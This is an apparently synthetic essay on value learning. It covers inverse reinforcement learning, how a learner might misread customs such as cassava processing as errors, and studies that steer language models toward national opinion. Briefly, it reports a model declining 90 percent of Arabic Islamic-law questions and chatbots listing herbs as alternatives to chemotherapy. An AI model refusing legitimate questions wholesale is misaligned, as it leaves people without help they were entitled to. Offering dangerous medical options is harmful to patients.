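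But a listener without prejudice still has to work out how far to believe someone. Flint's residents could smell the water but could not detect lead without a test. The Xhosa prophets already had credibility among their followers. Members of a community also disagree. A Navajo accused of witchcraft, for example, would have given a different account from the accuser's.

### Four tests

The philosophers' advice mainly helps an observer avoid judging too soon. The human cases suggest four tests for deciding whether there is a mistake.

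One test is whether the practice has survived feedback from its results. Survival is stronger evidence when failure is quick and obvious, as when badly prepared cassava makes people vomit, than when harm is slow or hard to trace. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports cognitive impairment even among children without konzo in affected parts of Congo, and few parents could connect that with cassava. When feedback is slow, the best substitute is to compare people who follow the practice with people who have dropped it. European maize eaters provided such a comparison by accident. But the two groups must live in similar conditions, and a custom that once worked may stop working when the environment changes.

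It also matters whether the people who bear a custom's burdens can see them. Tukanoan women know how long their work takes because they do it. A pregnant woman who avoids eggs knows what she is giving up, but she may not know how it affects the baby. When people keep a custom whose burdens they understand and could refuse, that suggests they value it, but their compliance shows very little if they would be punished for refusing.

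The third test is whether the disagreement persists once both sides know the same facts. Suppose a farmer refuses new seed because she thinks it poisons the soil. If she plants it after learning that it is harmless, her refusal was a factual error. If she still refuses because the seed fails in droughts, her refusal is an informed difference. The observer has to learn too, so someone who recommends sweet cassava should change the advice after hearing about the thieves.

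This test fails when neither side has the crucial fact. A Spaniard and a Native American cook in the 16th century could have told each other everything they knew about maize and still disagreed about cooking it with lime. People may also have good reason to distrust what they are told. A farmer who has been cheated by seed sellers would be sensible to doubt the next one, even if that seller was telling the truth.

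Finally, an observer can ask whether the person would endorse the correction. This helps identify rational errors, which more facts may not resolve. Suppose the farmer avoids the seed only because it feels unlucky. If she thinks it over and is glad someone talked her out of it, her refusal was a rational error. But if she decides the feeling matters to her, the case for correcting her is much weaker.

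Endorsement can come too early, though. A Tukanoan mother might be grateful to hear that she could skip most of the work, and remain grateful until her family fell ill years later. People also agree with confident experts out of politeness or fear. Their endorsement is better evidence if they could safely have said no and still approve after living with the results.

A model can ask the farmer what happened to each kind of seed in the last drought before it tells her that she is wrong, since it cannot wait for a harvest within a single conversation.

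## When would a system that infers people's values mistake a cultural difference for an error?

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from what they do. It can easily mistake a cultural difference for an error if it is overconfident in its factual assumptions and doesn't treat people's practices as evidence about them. More observation alone can't prevent this, because people's behavior doesn't show which part of it, if any, is a mistake.

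### How a machine infers preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is easy to write down for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's behavior and infers a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, under which that behavior would make sense.

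Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning they know of is in Google Maps. Google researchers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

The method needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how people's wants turn into choices. The strictest one is that people always take the best option. A common, more forgiving one is that they take better options more often:

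probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

Here β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose a driver takes the scenic route on 73 percent of trips and the highway on 27 percent. If β = 1, she must value the scenic route about 1 unit more than the highway, because ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

The value of an option depends partly on what it is likely to lead to, so the learner also needs to know what the driver expects to happen on each road. The usual shortcut is to assume that she expects the same things the learner does.

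### Why any values fit any behavior

People also make mistakes, so a learner has to infer two things at once. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call them the reward function *R* and the planner *p*. The planner is the rule that turns what a person wants into what she does, including all her biases and errors. A planner and a reward function explain a person's behavior, π, if

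*p*(*R*) = π

A Tukanoan woman who spends days preparing bitter cassava may want a healthy family and plan well. She may instead want her family to fall ill, but always do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or she may follow the custom regardless of what she wants, in which case her behavior is no evidence of her wants. All three explanations predict the same behavior. A system that accepted the second explanation and tried to help her would remove the steps that make the food safe.

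Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function, or set of values, is compatible with every behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behavior. More data doesn't help, because they already assume that the learner knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the learner does, some set of values fits the behavior and makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

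When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of wants and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program has to reproduce the person's behavior, and the explanation "she just does this" needs almost no code beyond that. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few characters, so describing a woman who wants a healthy family and plans well takes about as much code as describing one who wants the opposite and plans backward.

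A sensible explanation is probably longer than "she just does this", because it has to specify each bias precisely, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and the proofs about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language. But the objection about reversed wants doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify what someone values.

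### Whose idea of a mistake?

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants or whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption would be that mothers don't want to poison their children.

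People don't always agree on how to explain behavior or on what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors in systematically different ways, and other research in which basic intuitions about rationality varied between cultures. Opinions also vary within a culture. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of someone's behavior therefore partly reflects the background of the person giving it.

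Armstrong and Mindermann cite these studies to argue that sensible explanations are complicated. They did not measure how often a value learner would misjudge people from another culture. But their argument implies that such a learner can't get its normative assumptions from behavior, so it has to get them from somebody, and they may reflect that person's culture. The assumption about mothers and poison is safe nearly everywhere, but it would be much less safe to assume that a woman who gives up a career for her family must be acting against her own wishes.

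### Inferring false beliefs along with preferences

One response is to build particular kinds of mistake into the behavioral model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation.

They represent temptation by multiplying the value of anything *d* days away by 1 / (1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. Someone with this level of impatience plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes. This is an error of rationality, because the choice goes against her own plan and doesn't depend on any false belief.

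In the model, a possible person is a combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, awareness of her own impatience, and randomness in her choices. The learner considers many such combinations and applies Bayes' rule:

probability of a person, given her actions ∝ probability of the actions, given that person × prior probability of that person

In the test case, a walker on a small map takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a donut store on the shorter route that she knows would tempt her. Or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. The algorithm allows for both explanations, and so did people who saw the same map.

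In another test, the walker went to a donut store twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59 percent chance that she preferred the café, because temptation could explain the visits to the donut store. Of 50 human judges, 54 percent agreed, which is close to an even split. The comparison with people is also a limited test of accuracy, since it can't reveal an error that the algorithm and the judges share.

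The noodle shop explanation works only because the learner's map correctly shows the shop as closed. Here "false belief" means a belief that disagrees with that map, and the map is right because the researchers drew it. In a real town, the walker might know that the shop had reopened that morning. A learner with last week's map would then mislabel the walker's correct belief as false.

### Can researchers find out what people believe?

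Researchers can sometimes tell an error from a difference in values if they already know what the person wants. A tennis player serving in a professional match presumably wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used this assumption to infer how servers thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances, and that attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly recommends first observing people on tasks where researchers know the reward.

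We can extend the method to cassava by assuming that a mother wants her family to stay healthy. If she does the long processing for that reason, she must believe it helps. But the learner still can't tell whether she is right. Researchers can check beliefs about tennis against the results of many serves, but nobody has kept such records for most customs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows when a learner that knows how a person's beliefs shape her feedback can recover her values. Roughly, any two sets of values that would lead her to give the same feedback must also agree on how good each course of action really is. This condition, too, concerns her values, and meeting it does not show whether her beliefs are true.

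Many economists avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and note that even methods that never estimate those probabilities usually rely on it. It rules out false beliefs, so the learner has to explain every unusual choice in some other way, usually as a preference. The learner will still misread people if its own information is wrong. If it assumed with certainty that the long processing was useless and that the woman knew this, it would infer that she liked the work or the sourdough flavor, and it might suggest a quicker recipe with the same flavor.

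Such a learner would also miss the connection between the processing and health. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function only scores outcomes, so it can record that she values both, but not that she values one because of the other. A learner without that information can't tell that Miriam would lose interest in a vaccine that didn't work.

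*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to Latino and White Americans playing an online cooking game. Latino players shared more onions per soup delivered, and the algorithm inferred a higher reward for helping, which the study treats as a difference in values. That interpretation is respectful and may well be right, but the groups could also have differed in how much help they thought the other player needed. The amount of sharing alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

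Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are wrong. That distinction is close to the one between rational and factual errors, so value learners have few established methods for telling those errors apart.

### How much does a wrong assumption matter?

No model of human behavior will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. For example, most models assume that people are indifferent to risk. If a farmer turned down higher-yielding seed because it fails in droughts, a system that valued every sack of grain equally would have to conclude that she was irrational or didn't want a bigger harvest.

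How much error a learner can tolerate depends on how it assumes people choose. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee of finding the right values if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that assumes people take better options more often will still identify the best course of action if people choose by some other rule, as long as they take the best option most often in every situation. It can therefore tolerate occasional slips, but a person who *usually* gives in to temptation would mislead it.

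Neither model guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about what actions lead to. The 2023 paper suggested that a small error of this kind would presumably do little harm, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this can't be guaranteed. They measure the distance between two sets of values as 0 if they rank all courses of action identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes, it can't guarantee that the values it infers are less than 0.5 from the true ones.

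Suppose a farmer's choices show that new seed is worth 5 units more to her than her old seed, and the learner assumes that drought comes one year in ten. She might gain 5 units every year, or she might gain 20 in a normal year and lose 130 in a drought, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 130 is also 5. The learner can't tell these apart. But if drought comes one year in five, as the farmer knows, the second set of values makes the new seed worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 130 = −10. If the learner had settled on those values and then corrected its drought figure, it would classify her sensible choice as a mistake.

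If the gains and losses were more extreme, a much smaller error about drought would be enough. The result may exaggerate the danger in practice because it concerns the worst case, and one such strange set of values is enough to break the guarantee. Researchers could rule out implausible values in advance, but they might rule out the true ones too. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong behavioral model led to large errors in the inferred values, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

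### A worked example with cassava

In this example with invented numbers, a learner has to decide whether to advise a woman to skip the long processing of her cassava. Its training text contains little about the subject, so it estimates only a 2 percent chance that the processing is needed. Skipping it saves 3 units of time and effort if it isn't needed and causes 50 units of harm through illness if it is.

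The expected gain from skipping is

0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 50 = 2.94 − 1.00 = 1.94

The learner therefore advises her to skip it. It should leave her alone only if the chance that the processing is needed, *q*, is high enough for the expected loss to exceed the expected saving:

50*q* > 3(1 − *q*), so *q* > 3/53, or about 5.7 percent

So far the learner has not used the fact that people do the long processing at all. Suppose communities keep such a practice in 45 percent of the places where it is needed and 5 percent of the places where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the practice multiplies the odds that it is needed by nine, from 2:98 to 18:98, which is a probability of about 16 percent. The expected gain from skipping it falls to about −5.2, so the learner should defer to her.

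At 16 percent, she is still probably wrong by the learner's estimate, but the learner defers to her because the possible harm is much larger than the saving. If the harm from the illness were 5 units instead of 50, the threshold would be 3/8, or 37.5 percent, and the learner should advise her to skip the processing even after taking the practice into account.

The table shows how much depends on the learner's starting point, with the original stakes:

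| Chance that processing is needed, before counting the practice | After counting it | Chance that her belief is false, after counting it | Advice if the practice is ignored | Advice if the practice is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | Skip | Skip |
| 2% | 15.5% | 84.5% | Skip | Keep |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | Keep | Keep |

The woman does the same thing in every row. The learner can infer from her behavior that she believes the processing is needed, but to call that belief *false* it also has to judge that the processing isn't needed. If it ignores the practice as evidence, that judgment comes entirely from its prior. A learner that started with a 2 percent probability that the processing is needed would therefore report a 98 percent chance that her belief is false.

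The first row shows that counting the practice isn't always enough. If the learner's prior is below about 0.7 percent, evidence that multiplies the odds by nine still leaves the probability under the threshold. A skewed model could therefore go wrong by ignoring local practice or by starting with a prior too low for reasonable evidence to raise it above the threshold.

The factor of nine is the least well-supported number in the example. The learner would defer as long as the practice were about three times as likely in communities that need it as in those that don't. But the Tukanoans also like the flavor that the two-day wait produces. If 20 percent of communities that didn't need the processing kept it for the flavor, the factor would fall to 2.25. The probability would then reach only 4.4 percent, and the learner would tell her to skip it. The learner also can't treat every household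 in a village as separate evidence, because neighbors copy one another. For customs that spread for reasons unrelated to their effects, such as obedience to a prophet, the factor could be close to 1.

The learner could also have someone test the bread for cyanide, and it has more reason to do so if it takes the woman's practice into account. If it ignores the practice, a conclusive test is worth at most 1 unit, because it would avoid a 2 percent chance of losing 50. Taking the practice into account raises the test's value to about 2.5 units, because the test would probably let her save the work safely.

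### From a skewed language model to a wrong diagnosis

A language model could supply the facts in such a system, since it is a convenient source of general knowledge. A cultural difference would then be mistaken for an error through a series of steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model knows less about some places than others | Strong for official statistics and for facts found mainly in local sources |
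| It therefore gives too low a chance that an unfamiliar local practice is useful | Indirect |
| A value learner relies on the model for its facts | No clear example, though such a system would be easy to build |
| Wrong facts lead the learner to a wrong diagnosis | Proved possible, but nobody knows how often it would happen |
| The system acts on the diagnosis | Partial, from chatbots that correct users' beliefs |

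The closest evidence for the second step is Guan's finding that several models gave a good forecaster's record little weight when he made claims about spirits. But they gave it much more weight when his claims were about natural causes. Soaking cassava involves natural causes, so the finding doesn't establish that models would dismiss the practice. Cassava may also be a poor test of current models, since researchers have written a good deal about its cyanide. The risk is greater for practices that nobody has studied, which are also the hardest to test.

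The third step matters less for an ordinary chatbot, which already has to use its own knowledge to guess what a user wants and whether she is mistaken. But the mathematical results apply only loosely to a chatbot, because they concern learners that infer values from behavior, and a chatbot can also ask.

The most direct test would be to show models the same choice made by people from different cultures and ask whether it reflects an error or a preference. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though one may exist. Two studies come close.

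In Borah and colleagues' scenarios, which set customs against personal preferences, changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The models were most willing to allow preferences about taste, style or identity, followed by those about health, diet or safety, and least willing to allow those based on convenience or habit. A woman who said she soaked cassava out of habit might therefore get less deference than one who mentioned the flavor, even if both were protecting their families. However, the researchers asked the models only what someone should do, not whether the person was mistaken.

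*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared real people's choices between lotteries with choices simulated by models. GPT-4o and o1-mini were less accurate in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. A learner that relied on these models in Chinese would start with a less accurate account of how people choose. But the study measured how well the models predicted choices and did not ask the models to explain them.

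A proper test would need cases where researchers already know the answer, such as food taboos that protect pregnant women from toxic fish and others that deprive them of harmless, nourishing food. Each model would estimate the chances that a woman refused a food because of a false belief, poor reasoning, knowledge the model lacked, or different values. The researchers would then change only her country. If a model rated a false belief as more likely in Fiji than in France for the same fish and the same risk, it would be treating her country as evidence of error.

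## What reduces the skew, and at what price?

Researchers and developers have tried four main ways to bring a model's answers closer to those of people in a particular country: naming the culture in the prompt, writing in the local language, training the model further on survey answers, and building a model locally. Naming the culture takes almost no effort and has the best evidence, though it makes the match worse for some countries. All four methods aim at a national average, which may be wrong for the person asking. Asking users what they want avoids that problem, but they then wait longer for help.

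### Naming the culture

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as or for a person from a specific country. The instruction adds no facts, so the model can only use what it has already learned about that country.

Tao and colleagues repeated the ten questions of the cultural map, this time telling each GPT model that it was born and living in one of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from the real positions fell from 2.42 map units to 1.57, and GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo improved by similar amounts. These three models' answers moved closer to the real positions for 71 to 81 percent of countries. For the other 19 to 29 percent, or 20 to 31 countries, the instruction didn't help or moved the answers further away.

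When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default answers were already close to Finland's, so the instruction had almost no room to improve them and a lot of room to make them worse. The same was true for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra. A company that added the user's country to every prompt would therefore serve its Jordanian users better at the expense of its Finnish ones. A large initial gap doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

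Newer models also give mixed results. Luther and Brown tested eight models on six countries in December 2025, and seven moved closer overall when the prompt named the country. They report improvements of 16.7 percent for GPT-5 and 12.8 percent for Claude Opus 4, while Llama 3.1 moved about 27 percent farther away. These percentages may be slightly off, because the paper divides by the wrong number in at least one case. It reports a 31 percent improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose total distance fell from 1,037 to 792, but that is a 24 percent reduction when divided by the starting distance.

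Across the eight models, the fit improved by 22 percent for India, 19 percent for Japan and 17 percent for China. It worsened by 4 percent for Iran and 14 percent for France. Telling the models to answer as French people brought them 12 percent closer to the United States.

### Writing in the local language

People who write in Turkish mostly live in Turkey, so a Turkish prompt might bring out Turkish views without naming the country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested this separately from cultural prompting. It gave 63 survey items in 11 languages to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and paired each language with one country. Native speakers corrected the translations.

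One measure was whether the models' answers to a question varied across the 11 countries in the same way as people's. These are the average correlations for the two surveys:

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, named culture | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, named culture | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming the culture helped more than changing the language, and on this measure it worked best in English. Luther and Brown found the same order for China and the United States. Writing in Chinese alone reduced six models' total distance from China by 15 percent, naming Chinese culture in English reduced it by 30 percent, and naming the culture in Chinese reduced it by 22 percent.

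Steering left much of the skew in place. Under every type of prompt, the models' answers best matched those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When the models were told in English to answer as an Indian person, their answers correlated 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. The English prompt to answer as an Arab person moved the models furthest from the four best-matched countries, but their answers then matched those of Iranians (0.67) better than those of Egyptians (0.48), the Arab public in the comparison. The models may represent the Middle East in general better than Egypt in particular, although the Iranian and Egyptian surveys left out different questions. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

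Local-language prompts can still bring out local facts, but they have practical limits as a way to convey values. Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, and Tao and colleagues point out that many people have to write in English at work but would like the text to express their own values.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used a form that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then gave each model a profile of each group and asked it 100 times to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10.

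They scored each group by how far the model's distribution of answers was from the real one, with 0 as a perfect match and 1 as the worst possible. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it fitted worst and trained it on those groups' most common answers to at least 200 other questions, none of them about religion. The training took less than 15 minutes on a single processor. These are the average changes in distance on the question about God, where a minus sign means a better fit:

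| Groups | Bielik-11B, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik, a Polish model, improved on all five American groups, while Qwen got worse on four of its five Chinese ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned American response patterns that carried over to religion. But a general rise in Bielik's answers would explain most of the table, because higher answers fit Americans and Slovaks, whose real averages are 6.7 and 6.4, better than Chinese people, who average 2.8. Qwen's answers also rose for the Chinese group that the paper shows in detail, even though its training examples came from Chinese people. Both models may have started giving higher numbers without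 learning much about either culture.

The side effects were larger than the benefit. Bielik's distance fell by an average of 0.058 for the five American groups and rose by an average of 0.077 for the 23 Chinese groups. The five groups it fit worst were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterward. The average over all groups outside the training did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the damage.

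A developer could use the add-on only for the people it was meant for, but would then have to know or guess who each user is. The experiment covers just one survey question, so training on a wider range of countries might work better than its result suggests.

### Building a model locally

A local developer can choose the training text, the people who rate answers and the tokenizer. Bielik, built by the Polish open-source group SpeakLeash, is one of the few locally developed models with a published comparison with a foreign model of similar size. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared it with Google's Gemma 3 on the question about God before the extra training. The survey wave had no Polish data, so they used Slovakia as a stand-in.

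Bielik's average distance was 0.249 for Slovaks and 0.288 for Americans, while Gemma's was 0.306 and 0.293. Bielik had a clear advantage with Slovaks and almost none with Americans, as one would expect if building a model locally helped. But the evidence is weak. Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group in all three countries, so it is easy to beat. Bielik also fitted Chinese people better than Slovaks, perhaps because 52 percent of Chinese respondents answered 1, which makes their distribution easier to match.

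Qwen3-4B showed no local advantage. Its distance from Chinese people was 0.436, the largest of the nine pairings of model and country, which fits Luther and Brown's results for DeepSeek. Luther and Brown also say that Swedish and Japanese efforts to build national models have had limited results and that such training is expensive. A company with users in many countries might need several models.

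The content of the training text probably matters more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which English training data reflecting Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese data reflecting Western ones. The same applies to facts, as training on Igbo did not teach N-ATLaS Nigerian statistics. Local developers have had clearer success in reducing cost. Sarvam's tokenizer made Indian languages much cheaper to use, but this doesn't change a model's values.

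### Who disappears into the average?

Each of these methods can replace an American default with a national one, but many people differ from their country's average. The prompt that brought GPT-4o within 0.36 units of Jordan's average would also make it answer a Jordanian dissenter with the majority's view. Researchers would count that answer as a success because they measured distance from the national average.

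Training on the most common answer makes this worse. In the American survey data, 37 percent of men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education gave God the top score of 10. A model trained on that group's most common answer would learn that these men answer 10, although 63 percent of them don't. Adding personal details to the prompt may not help much. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 percent of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks.

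A model's version of the average person from a country can also be a caricature. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* had Gemini describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several answers by calling the questioner "Comrade".

Such mistakes matter more in advice, where models already tend to apply customs too strictly. Prompting them to respect local values could make that worse. Local models carry a similar risk, because a model that matched the Polish average perfectly would still be wrong about many Poles who never go to church.

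### Should human rights set a limit?

Moving a model toward local opinion can also mean moving it toward local prejudice. Zhou and colleagues found more human rights violations in the answers of BLOOM and Qwen, their least WEIRD models, but the reported gap of 2 to 4 percentage points is with GPT-4 alone. The full results, as percentages of answers that three judging models flagged by majority vote, are less consistent:

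| Document | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Qwen | Llama-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 11.9 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 13.5 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Arab charter | 10.8 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| African charter | 13.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 15.2 |

GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, had almost the same rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and the highest rate under the Southeast Asian one. It was also one of two models to agree that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. GPT-4 did best throughout, but that may be because its post-training was more thorough.

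The judging method is also too rough to settle such small differences. It agreed with human labels on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers, so its error rate was larger than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst models. Some of the flagged answers described an abuse without endorsing it. For example, the judges flagged the answer "fairly often" to a question about how often a country's elections kept opposition candidates from running. The study is therefore weak evidence that making a model less WEIRD makes it worse on human rights, although the conflict is real for particular questions.

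Zhou and colleagues suggest training human rights principles into models through a written constitution. One good argument for this is that equal rights protect people whose views are lost in an average. If most men in a country think a wife needs her husband's permission to work, a model that matches public opinion will fail the women who disagree. Human rights principles are also harder to dismiss as one company's taste, because they are public and the regional charters share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity and equality.

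The main argument against it is that somebody has to apply such general principles to particular cases. Two of the researchers labeled the sample themselves and disagreed on 12 percent of it, including whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates rights or expresses a preference. The documents also differ in emphasis, and the African charter gives more weight to collective rights. If a skewed model interprets the principles, it could present its own norms as universal.

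A limit based on rights seems easiest to defend when it covers what a model recommends doing to other people. A model should be able to describe an unequal custom accurately and help a woman who has decided to give up her job for her family, but it should not help a husband force his wife to give up hers.

### Asking before correcting

A model can also avoid guessing. If a newly married woman writes that both families expect her to stop working, it can ask whether she wants to continue, then set out options such as refusing, working part-time or agreeing to a break with a set return date. If she seems to have a fact wrong, then before correcting her it can say how sure it is and ask what she has seen. None of the experiments above compared this approach with cultural prompting or training, so the case for it rests on argument.

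The obvious drawback of clarifying questions is the time they take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering one takes each user 1 unit of effort and dealing with an answer based on a wrong assumption takes 10. Asking is then worthwhile when the default assumption would be wrong for more than 10 percent of users. If it is wrong for 5 percent of users in one country and 30 percent in another, the model should ask only in the second.

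A developer who looks only at the overall figure could miss this. If 90 percent of users live in the first country, the default fails

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent

of them overall, which is below the threshold. The developer would turn the question off, and nearly a third of users in the second country would get advice based on a wrong assumption. Asking everybody would fix this but would waste most people's time. It would also cost the most in languages that need many tokens.

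Models can also go too far in expressing uncertainty and offering options. A model that expresses every doubt may become useless, as Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly did when it declined to answer 90 percent of Arabic questions about Islamic law. Listing options can mislead people, as when chatbots listed herbs as alternatives to chemotherapy. It makes sense mainly when the choice depends on a person's values.

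A model should correct some mistakes plainly and at once. If a user says that her family burns charcoal indoors overnight with the windows shut, as her grandparents did, the model should first tell her that carbon monoxide can kill them in their sleep. It can then ask how else they could heat the room. The danger is well established, the harm is irreversible, and none of the family's values depend on the fumes being harmless.

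A model should usually have stronger evidence before it advises dropping a customary precaution, such as soaking cassava, than before it advises adding one, because wrongly dropping a precaution could do far more harm than keeping an unnecessary one. The exception is a precaution that itself does harm, such as giving up eggs and milk during pregnancy. In that case, the model should explain the risk and ask what the woman eats instead.
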